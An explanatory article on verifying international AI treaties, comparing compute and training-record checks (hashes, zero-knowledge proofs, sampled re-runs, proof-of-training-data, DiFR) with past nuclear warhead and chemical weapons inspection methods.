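# Can international AI treaties be verified without sharing sensitive model or compute information?

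## What a treaty would check and what each side needs to hide

Verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. States that agreed to limit or report some kinds of AI work would want it for the same reason they once wanted it for missiles, which is that restraint is a bad deal if a rival only pretends to share it. The evidence would lie in AI models, the data and code behind them, what customers type, and the number and location of a country's chips, and neither companies nor governments will show these to a competitor. No AI treaty with checks of this kind is in force as of October 2026. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, still discusses a treaty between the United States and China as hypothetical.

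An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training computes the weights by passing huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting it, while inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Both use thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on real numbers, which roughly predicts how capable the model will be.

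Suppose two states agree to declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold chosen only for illustration. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day at full speed, according to figures in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would keep 10,000 chips busy for about four months. An inspector who stood beside them the whole time would see racks, cables and cooling pipes. The inspector couldn't tell from these whether the chips were doing one undeclared run, doing ten separate legal runs of 10^25 FLOP, answering chatbot customers or modelling the climate. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell jobs like climate modelling from AI training. He also points out that harmful and beneficial training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and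 data.

Checking compliance from outside, without an inspector, does not help much. Satellites can find the building, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, calls it a "large leap" from there to knowing what the building is for. The traffic on the cables outside is encrypted. Testing the company's public products would miss anything it never released. Even a limit as crude as the rule's FLOP total involves two trade secrets, because the total depends on the model's architecture and the amount of training data.

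### Four checks

Baker and colleagues split verification into four claims. The prover is the party that runs the computers and must show that it complies, and the verifier is the party that checks. The prover first declares its large computing sites and what it used them for, and each claim then rules out one way of cheating.

| Claim to check | A cheat it should catch | Evidence that would settle it | Who guards the evidence |
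|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work happened as declared | A run three times the reported size | Weights, code, training data, intermediate results | The AI company |
| The declared work has the properties that the rules require | An honestly reported run that skipped a required safety test | The model, its data and its outputs | The AI company |
| Known data centres did nothing else | A secret run between two declared ones | A full account of what the chips did, customer and government work included | The company and the state |
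| No data centres are hidden | An unlisted building full of chips | Chip numbers, purchases and sites | The state and the chip owners |

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have taken place. But a sensible cheater will target the weakest check, so the whole arrangement catches violations about as often as that check does. A cheater can also split the violation, doing half of a forbidden run on known chips and half in a hidden building. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the real limit.

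All this concerns large-scale computing, which they define as the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Smaller jobs mostly fall outside this scope, as does much of what happens after training. Shavit concedes that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya questions whether a FLOP limit is worth checking, because he expects compute totals to be too coarse to expose covert development. He wants evidence that can identify every pass of data through a model, because rules on which models may run, and for what purpose, would need it. Such rules probably do need that much detail, but evidence that detailed contains nearly everything the prover would like to keep secret.

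### The secrets

A company most needs to protect its model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The architecture and training code contain the methods that give the company its lead, and the training data may be both expensive and private. The company also needs to protect customer traffic, most of which belongs to people and firms that did not sign the treaty.

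States guard information about how many chips they have, where those chips are, how much capacity they hold in reserve, and above all what their armed forces and intelligence services compute. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that a future treaty might have to cover even military and intelligence computing. They think states would tolerate very few verification methods there, because disclosures that prove compliance can also make the inspected state less safe.

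Sources disagree about how sensitive a plain list of chips would be. Baker and colleagues consider it much less sensitive than a record of what the chips did, because a rival gains little directly from the list. They admit that an enemy could use it to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, is more cautious and warns that location or computing capacity alone could reveal other strategic information. Much would depend on the country, since a state with far fewer chips than its rivals suppose would want to keep the number secret.

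The verifier also needs to keep its tests secret. A test for whether a model helps with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass. Harack therefore prefers software to human inspectors for sensitive material. Inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it will output only a verdict.

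### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital, the string begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the string, or to find other data that gives the same string. The weights of a huge model also give a 64-character string, and changing one number in the file gives a completely different one.

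A commitment uses a hash to fix a fact now and reveal it later, or never. Suppose a state wants to commit today to the number of chips it has at a site, which is 12,400. If it hashed only the number, a rival could find it within moments by hashing every number up to a million. So the state adds a long random string to the number, hashes the two together and gives the rival the result. If the rival challenges it next year, the state reveals the number and the string, and the rival hashes them to check that the result matches the original. The state can't switch to another number, such as 9,000, because the hash would no longer match.

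In Shavit's design, the prover commits to the model's weights. At random moments, each chip would hash the part of the model in its memory, and the verifier could later ask for the weights behind that hash, knowing that no others would match it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the verifier receives only hashes and the prover keeps the text. A commitment prevents the prover from changing a record later, but the prover can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one.

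A zero-knowledge proof goes further and shows that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. In a common classroom example, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball and suspects they are identical. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them to a friend and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince him that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

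Under the treaty, a prover might show that the records behind a certain hash describe a training run of fewer than 10^26 FLOP. The verifier would learn only that, and nothing about the model. The proof would cover only the records that the prover had committed to, so it would not reveal a run left out of them.

### Why a few thousand checks can be enough

No verifier could check everything, because a single fast link at the edge of a data centre carries millions of packets a second. The usual solution is for the prover to commit to all its records and then open a few at random.

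Let p be the share of records that are false. One record drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − p. If the verifier draws n records independently, all of them are honest with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier draws n = 3,000 records, the probability of finding no false record is 0.999^3000, or about 0.05, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the cheat. Cankaya and colleagues give 3,200 checks for a 96% chance. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,000 draws are as effective on a trillion records as on a million, as long as one in a thousand is false.

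Sampling suits violations that have to be large. If the cheat needs to falsify only one record in 10,000, the same 3,000 checks catch it about 26% of the time, and the verifier needs 30,000 checks to get back to 95%. Shavit's estimates for inspecting chips show the same effect. He assumes that each chip logs its weights about once in ten days and that the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP by an owner of 100,000 chips, 60 inspections a year would be enough. If the owner has ten million chips, the verifier needs about 6,000 a year, because inspectors have to find the same run among a hundred times as many chips. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, among ten million chips would take 2.4 million inspections a year.

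It also depends on the prover committing to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. Otherwise, the prover could falsify only the others. Each check must also detect false records reliably. If it catches only half of them, p is in effect halved and the verifier needs 6,000 draws instead of 3,000. If hardware faults make one honest record in a thousand fail its check, 3,000 draws would produce about three false alarms. Cankaya points out that a failed match doesn't show whether the cause was malice or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A cheat who expects the verifier to dismiss failed checks is less deterred by them.

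Even when all this works, whether a 95% chance of detection is good enough depends on who is cheating. Cryptographers had mostly designed protocols either for parties who follow the rules but peek, which is too trusting, or for parties who will do anything at all, which makes protocols very inefficient. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) described an opponent between the two, who will break any rule but only if unlikely to be caught. Against this opponent, a protocol only needs to detect any attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor. In the paper's basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a calculation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, so a cheat has a one-in-two chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to nine in ten.

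Nearly all work on AI verification adopts this picture of the prover. It seems to fit a government that wants both the benefits of a treaty and a secret advantage. According to Cankaya, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. The penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but nearly four times as large if it is 26%. However, if a state believes that one secret run would put it permanently ahead, no penalty is large enough, so no amount of sampling helps.

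The verifier may also be a covert adversary that tries to steal the model weights, and the risk of being caught offers less protection against this. A prover who hides a run of 10^26 FLOP has to keep hiding it for months, and every false record adds to the risk of detection. But a verifier needs to steal the weights only once, and discovering the theft afterwards does not make them secret again. Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating, including access to the other side's private data. So Cankaya does not rely on sampling to protect the prover. In his design, the verifier's devices may send out only what both sides agreed beforehand, and the prover gets a copy of every transmission.

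## How weapons inspectors have checked secret warheads and chemical plants

The risk that inspectors will learn secrets has shaped nuclear arms control for decades. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count without seeing inside a warhead. New START, which expired in February 2026, covered only deployed strategic weapons. A treaty on stored or retired warheads would also need a way to tell whether a sealed container holds a real warhead or a dummy.

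Radiation detectors can verify a warhead, but an unprotected reading would show what the warhead is made of and how its parts are arranged. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that such a leak could help another country build a weapon, or let a rival model the owner's weapons well enough to weaken its deterrent. Laboratories have spent decades developing ways to verify warheads without revealing this information, but no treaty has used them. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues also note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state.

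### Sealed computers that show only pass or fail

An information barrier lets a detector take the full secret reading but keeps it inside a sealed computer, which shows the inspector only a green or red light. The computer can check for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, took this approach. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that checking agreed properties tells the host, the country that owns the warhead, exactly which fakes would pass. The alternative is to compare the item with a template, a stored reading from a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

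American laboratories built several information barriers. Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) combined hardware and software barriers with agreed procedures. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999), CIVET was used to check warheads and warhead parts in exercises for the US energy and defence departments. Sandia National Laboratories' TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) drew on Sandia's experience at Pantex, the American warhead plant, where staff had used an earlier Sandia system since 1994 to identify plutonium cores inside closed containers.

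*Trusted Radiation Identification System*, by Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, describes how TRIS works. A detector measures the gamma rays from the item, and a computer reduces the spectrum to the counts in 17 energy bands. It subtracts the background radiation and compares the result with the template. The score is roughly the average squared difference between the two, measured in units of the expected error. Two readings of the same object should score about 1. TRIS passes any item that scores below 4, which allows typical differences of up to twice the expected error.

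The steel canister holds two identical small computers separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret readings, and the "black" one runs the inspector's keypad and four-line display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate, and once secret data is present they exchange only numbered codes. If the red computer sends the code for a match, the black one displays a message already stored in its memory.

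Both sides still have to trust the canister. The host needs to check that it contains no hidden memory or transmitter, which arms controllers call certification. The inspector needs to check that it doesn't show green no matter what is inside, which they call authentication. Satisfying both sides is hard because whichever one last had the equipment alone could have altered it.

Sandia gave priority to protecting the secret, so the host supplies the equipment and the inspector gets several ways to check it. In about ten minutes, a scanner reads the pattern of metal crystals in the canister's welds, which is unique to each canister. The scan would also reveal a hole that someone had drilled and hidden. The inspector can type in a number, which each computer hashes together with its software, and the results must match those from an identical processor known to be sound. The host and the inspector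 each supply a secret random number, and TRIS uses both to make the key that signs the template, so neither side can work out the key from its own number.

These checks cover the canister and the software but not the inside of the chips, so a rigged chip could return the right hash and still carry out other instructions. Modern chips have millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, and Kowitt and colleagues say current inspection techniques cannot confirm that none of them does anything undeclared. After TRIS and more than a decade of further work, the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security still said in its slides (2020) that authenticating and certifying information barriers was "extremely difficult".

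Some researchers have proposed using 1980s computers, whose coarser chips are easier to inspect. The barrier designed by Kowitt and colleagues has no computer, only a circuit of about 500 separate parts, each around a centimetre in size, which either side could X-ray or cut open. It counts neutrons that pass through the item and arrive within either of two agreed time windows. Slower neutrons arrive later, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular speeds, so uranium-235 lowers the count in one window but not in the other. A row of lights shows the count in binary.

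In tests at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference is six times the statistical error. The raw secret signal passes through only 15 of the parts.

The result is good, but the test was narrow. The targets were simple sheets of uranium. The researchers had no plutonium and did not try a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. They based the result on two days when the neutron generator was stable, because on other occasions its output varied by more than 15%. Inspectors would still have to check the detector, cables and power supply, and the study doesn't define a procedure for certifying any of the equipment.

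It does mention one possible safeguard, in which the inspector supplies n copies of the equipment and the host takes apart all but two. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies. But that is the chance that the host leaves two rigged copies intact. If the inspector rigs only one of the ten, the host leaves it intact 20% of the time, and one may be enough to record a secret.

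### Detectors that start partly full

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. Their protocol, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014), applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to a physical object. It can use bubble detectors, in which neutrons turn droplets of superheated liquid into visible bubbles. The detectors contain no electronics. Their bubbles stay in place, so the host can add some before the measurement.

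An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, sets out the steps. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site, because a country is unlikely to deploy dummies. The reference and the item to be checked go into sealed containers. The two sides agree on a total bubble count for each detector, say 1,000, which is about what it would record with nothing in the neutron beam. The inspector then announces which angles and detector positions to use. The host knows how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position, and secretly preloads each detector with the rest of the agreed total.

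With invented counts for three positions, the sums look like this:

| Position | Preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 350 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of the total, or about 32 for a count of 1,000. The 1,100 at position 2 is about three standard deviations too high, so the inspector would ask for a retest. The inspector already knew that a genuine item would give about 1,000 at every position.

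The preload must also vary at random, in the same way as a neutron count, or the scatter in the totals would reveal information. If the host put exactly 750 bubbles into the second detector every time, only the 250 from the beam would vary. Repeated totals would then scatter by about 16 instead of 32, and the inspector could work out that the beam had added about 250.

A dishonest host could preload the detectors to suit the fake, with 650 bubbles at position 2 instead of 750. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at the last moment which set to use on the reference and which on the item. If the host has prepared one set for the reference and one for the fake, the inspector will swap them half the time, and the totals will be 900 for the reference and 1,100 for the fake. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the host has a 1 in 32 chance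 of never being caught. The preload works like a commitment, because the host has to fix it before knowing how the inspector will use it.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium. They arranged the cubes under an aluminium hood, fired neutrons through them from one direction, and recorded the result on seven preloaded bubble detectors. They did this ten times for each arrangement and added up the bubbles, aiming for a total of 1,191 in each detector. When the cubes matched the reference, the totals varied around 1,191 about as much as expected by chance.

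The researchers then tried four fakes. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing a steel cube all produced clear differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. For such cases, the researchers recommended a stricter threshold or repeated tests. They also had to correct for detectors of unequal sensitivity and for bubbles that hid behind one another in the photographs used for counting. The experiment showed that the physics works for simple objects, but it involved no nuclear material.

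The same paper calculates the chance that a host escapes detection when it presents nine fakes beside one genuine reference. The host's best plan is to prepare nine preloads for the fakes and one for the reference. The inspector chooses at random which preload goes with which item, so the reference gets its own preload one time in ten. If a mismatch goes unnoticed 10% of the time, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, though more rounds would lower that.

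A panel convened at Sandia was less convinced that the protocol would work in a treaty. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) object in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the protocol shows only that the items match one another, as empty containers also would. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead that they have independent reason to trust, and they must keep watch over it from then on. Taking it from a deployed missile helps, but a host who expected this could have put a fake there earlier.

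The panel also found the secrecy fragile, because it depends on the test passing. If the item is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges show up in the counts. If the neutron beam stays off, the detectors show the whole preload, from which the inspector can calculate the secret image. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. Inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a known fake, which would also reveal part of the preload. The panel suggested tipping all the detectors into a box and counting them without their positions, but wasn't sure this would hide everything. It liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which would be useful with other kinds of detector too.

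*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to mask a warhead's signal by combining it with a second signal that the inspector doesn't know. Each isotope absorbs and re-emits photons at characteristic energies. The host adds a foil containing some of the same isotopes as the warhead, in amounts unknown to the inspector, and the detector records the combined effect of warhead and foil. If the reference warhead and the inspected item give the same signal with the same foil in place, they match. MIT News reports that the researchers tested the method on a simulated Soviet warhead, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes later proof-of-concept experiments at MIT.

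Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, developed a version of the foil method that uses neutrons and found that an inspector can still infer an upper limit on the amount of material in a warhead. If the combined reading fits six kilograms of plutonium, for example, the warhead contains at most six. They calculate that a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make the limit too loose to be useful. Kowitt and colleagues still worried that the recorded spectra contain too much data for anyone to prove them harmless, so they combined a foil of this kind with their 500-part circuit.

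### Covering up equipment in chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors routinely visit working plants that member states have declared. A plant that makes pesticides or medicines may handle chemicals that could also be used in weapons, and its production methods may be trade secrets. Any member state can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

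The inspected state has a say in what the inspectors see, under rules called managed access. The convention's Verification Annex allows staff to remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, and log off computers. The state may limit sample analysis to checking whether particular listed chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

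In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The restricted chemical test works much like an information barrier, because it shows whether a forbidden substance is present without revealing the other ingredients. But a chemist who walks through a plant can still learn something from the size and layout of the equipment, and the owner has to trust the inspectors not to pass it on.

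As far as is publicly known, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although governments have accused one another of violating the convention. The threat alone may deter cheating, and governments may also avoid requests because a formal accusation is politically risky and would be embarrassing if the inspectors found nothing. Either way, nobody knows how effective managed access would be against a state with something to hide.

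### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

AI verification faces almost the same problem of building electronics that both sides trust. Cankaya would treat any digital chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it had made it domestically. In his design, both sides have to trust only analog components that they can inspect. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and estimate that a serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years, partly by building a data centre that both sides have checked. No treaty depended on the warhead projects, so their slow progress doesn't prove that the problem can't be solved. But examining an AI model requires digital chips, which an information barrier that counts neutrons can do without.

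Reference objects are much harder to find in AI. Countries build many warheads to the same design, so an inspector can take one from a missile and compare others with it. A company usually does a large training run once. If it supplied a second run as a reference, the verifier would have just as much reason to doubt that one. The verifier can only check whether the records of the run agree with one another and with the rules. A finished model can serve as a reference only if the company has already committed to its weights. Comparing hashes then shows, without statistical noise, whether a file is the same model, but not how the company trained it.

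Another difference is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors who watch a warhead being taken apart know that it is gone, but watching an engineer delete a model doesn't show whether copies exist elsewhere. Copying also makes theft more serious, because stolen weights need only computers to run on, whereas a spy who learned a warhead's design would still need plutonium and a weapons factory to use it.

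Managed access looks closer to what AI inspectors would need, because data centres, like chemical plants, can use the same equipment for legal and forbidden work. An article on the security site War on the Rocks places AI data centres between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Chemical inspectors can leave the machinery covered and test a sample for traces of forbidden work, but the equivalent evidence in a data centre is the data itself.

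In a challenge inspection, the inspected state may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits for vehicles during that time, but a company could delete an AI model in minutes or send it out over a cable. AI inspectors would therefore need evidence the prover had committed to before anyone requested an inspection.

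## Re-running random samples of declared training and inference

In 2023, Shavit worked out how a company could commit to such evidence while it trains a model. A verifier could check a training run by repeating it with the same program and data and comparing the results, but this would take as much computing as the original run and require the company to hand over its data, code and weights. Shavit instead proposes repeating only short pieces of the run, on computers from which the verifier cannot copy anything.

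### From the chip's memory to a verdict

The procedure has six steps:

1. At random moments, each chip stores a hash of its part of the model. The company can't predict these moments, so it can't swap in other weights beforehand.
2. The company saves a transcript of the run. It contains the training code and settings, the data in the order in which the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
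3. The company gives the verifier hashes of the transcript, matched to the hashes from its chips.
4. The verifier chooses which segments to re-run. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
5. The company loads the real files into an isolated cluster of computers that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, trains onwards from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.
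6. The cluster reports only that the company passed or failed.

Once a transcript has passed, the cluster can run other programs on it, for example to add up the FLOP or to look for forbidden kinds of training data.

The hashes from the chips tie the transcript to what the hardware did. One chip's part of a large model holds millions or billions of numbers, so a different run would not produce the same ones by chance. If a company trained a forbidden model and submitted the transcript of a legal one, the transcript would not match the hashes. Companies also have to keep transcripts of small runs, because a hash doesn't show the size of the run that produced it.

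The verifier receives the verdict, the hashes and perhaps a few figures that help it choose which segments to re-run, such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints. These still leak some information. In Shavit's procedure, the company hands over a sequence of hashes of its training examples, so the verifier could probably count the hashes and learn how much training data there was.

The verifier has to trust the cluster to compute correctly and the chips to record the hashes, while the company has to trust the cluster not to leak or keep its data. Shavit did not build any of this, and he left the central problem, finding a reliable and efficient way to detect a false transcript, to future research. Later designs develop the cluster into a checking room, an isolated set of computers that both sides guard and that releases only an agreed verdict.

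### What 300 re-runs would cost and catch

Suppose a company declares a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100,000 equal segments, and the verifier re-runs 300 of them. Each segment takes 10^21 FLOP, so the check takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of the original run. That is about as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A hundred H100 chips working at full speed would need about five weeks.

The sampling rule gives the chance of detection, provided that re-running a false segment always exposes it:

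| False segments among the 100,000 | Chance that 300 re-runs include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 3% |

A 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 false segments would require 3,000 re-runs, which would take 3% of the run's compute. Shavit expects companies to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, so a verifier could use a sample larger than 300, but not many times larger.

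The length of the segments affects how much computation and storage the check needs. If the company had divided the same run into 1,000 long segments, re-running 300 of them would repeat 30% of the training. Short segments take less computation to check, but they require many more checkpoints, and one checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. At one terabyte each, 100,000 checkpoints would fill 100 petabytes of storage.

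In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) suggest a way around this, which they had not tested. The company would save fewer checkpoints at first. When the verifier picks a long segment, the company would repeat it on its own chips and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then re-run only a small piece.

### Faking the history of a model

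Shavit's idea of checking transcripts comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling disputes over who owns a model. The method relies on the owner having a record of the training that a thief who copied only the finished weights would lack. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes the proof as a series of encrypted checkpoints. Each comes with a list of the data that led to it and extra information, such as the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights.

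To check the proof, the verifier confirms that the starting weights look random, re-runs some segments, and measures how far each result is from the next checkpoint. It has to accept a small distance because hardware noise prevents two runs from ending with exactly the same weights.

By 2022, two papers had described false records that could pass the original proof-of-learning check. The check let the trainer choose the starting weights, the data and their order, and it accepted any result that was close enough. A treaty would give governments a stronger reason to forge records. Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgeries that cost less than the original training. A government that has done a forbidden run has the true transcript to work from, and might pay twice the cost of the run to hide it.

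Choi and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses with proof-of-training-data, which is evidence that a particular set of data produced a particular model. One of their tools prevents the company from choosing the initial weights or the order of the data. The company hashes its data set and uses the result as the seed, or starting number, for a random-number generator that determines both. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order, so the company can't look at the finished weights and then arrange a false data set to fit them.

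Another tool relies on the fact that a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues define memorisation as the average loss (the size of the model's prediction errors) on texts kept out of the training, minus the loss on the example in question. If the loss averages 3.30 on unseen texts and is 3.20 on a declared example (figures invented for illustration), memorisation is 0.10. Memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example and then slowly fade. The verifier can measure it by running the model on some of the data, which takes less compute than training, so it can test every segment this way and re-run only the suspicious ones.

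The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and then made several kinds of false records.

| False record | How the tests responded |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the data declared before it |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The model had not memorised the data declared for them, which was clear from 1% of the data |
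| Declared data left out of the training | The memorisation test told honest segments from false ones, even when only 5% of the data was missing |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | The memorisation test showed nothing, but re-running the segment gave different weights |

The memorisation tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data in every segment. Re-running segments takes additional compute. For the example run of 10^26 FLOP, the tests and the 300 re-runs together would take about 1.6% as much compute as the original training.

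Undeclared data is the most important case for a treaty, because a company that wanted to hide a forbidden skill would hide the data used to train it. The verifier can't test directly for data it doesn't know about, but re-running did expose the undeclared additions, an extra 50% of similar text or an extra 5% of computer code, when the verifier chose a segment that contained them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, as might small changes to the weights that insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

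The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because a company can't commit in advance to data that doesn't exist yet. This gap has grown since 2023 because AI companies now do a lot of reinforcement learning.

Choi and colleagues present the tests as a first proposal, without proof that they are secure. They found the same memorisation pattern in Pythia, a public family of models, and it was clearer in a model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. It also seemed weaker near the end of training. The experiments were tiny by current standards. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, making it about 15 million times smaller than the run in the example. The verifier in these experiments saw everything, and the researchers left it to others to combine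 the tests with an isolated cluster like Shavit's.

A transcript that passes therefore supports the claim that this model was trained mostly on these data. It can't show that the company trained no other model, so verifiers need the hashes from the chips to check that.

### Why the same sum can have two answers

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

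AI chips keep more digits than this, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time and divide the work among many small circuits. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip is processing together. Some chips also use their own approximations for functions such as square roots.

A tiny difference in rounding can change a language model's whole answer. The model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. If the top two scores are almost equal, rounding can decide which token ranks first, and the rest of the text then continues from that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

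A verifier that treated every mismatch as cheating would constantly accuse honest companies. But if it allowed small mismatches, the prover could exploit that tolerance to run a version of the approved model that uses less compute, do undeclared work alongside the declared work, or hide messages in the model's choice of words. Hashes don't help because they can't show that two results are nearly the same.

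### Measuring how far an answer strays

Karvonen and colleagues accept that results will differ and measure by how much. Their method depends on how language models make random choices. To vary a model's answers, most current software adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A generator produces these amounts from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

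In the version called Token-DiFR, the verifier knows the seed and has its own copy of the model. It feeds in the prompt together with the finished answer, recalculates the scores and adds the same random amounts to get a total for each possible token. At each position, it measures the gap between the total of the token it would have picked and the total of the token in the answer. If the tokens are the same, the gap is zero. If the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "river" and 7.29 for "stream", and the answer contains "stream", the gap is 0.02, which could easily come from rounding. If the answer contained a word with a total of 4.10, the gap would be 3.21, which rounding could hardly explain. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs it knows to be honest.

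Checking an answer is faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The researchers estimate that checking covers three to five times as many tokens in the same time.

The tests covered three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, each run in nine configurations, with about a million tokens collected per configuration. Five configurations were honest, although some used different chips or software. The other four each had an undeclared change: weights reduced to 4 bits each, a less precise memory of the conversation so far, a slightly more random choice of tokens, or the wrong random seed.

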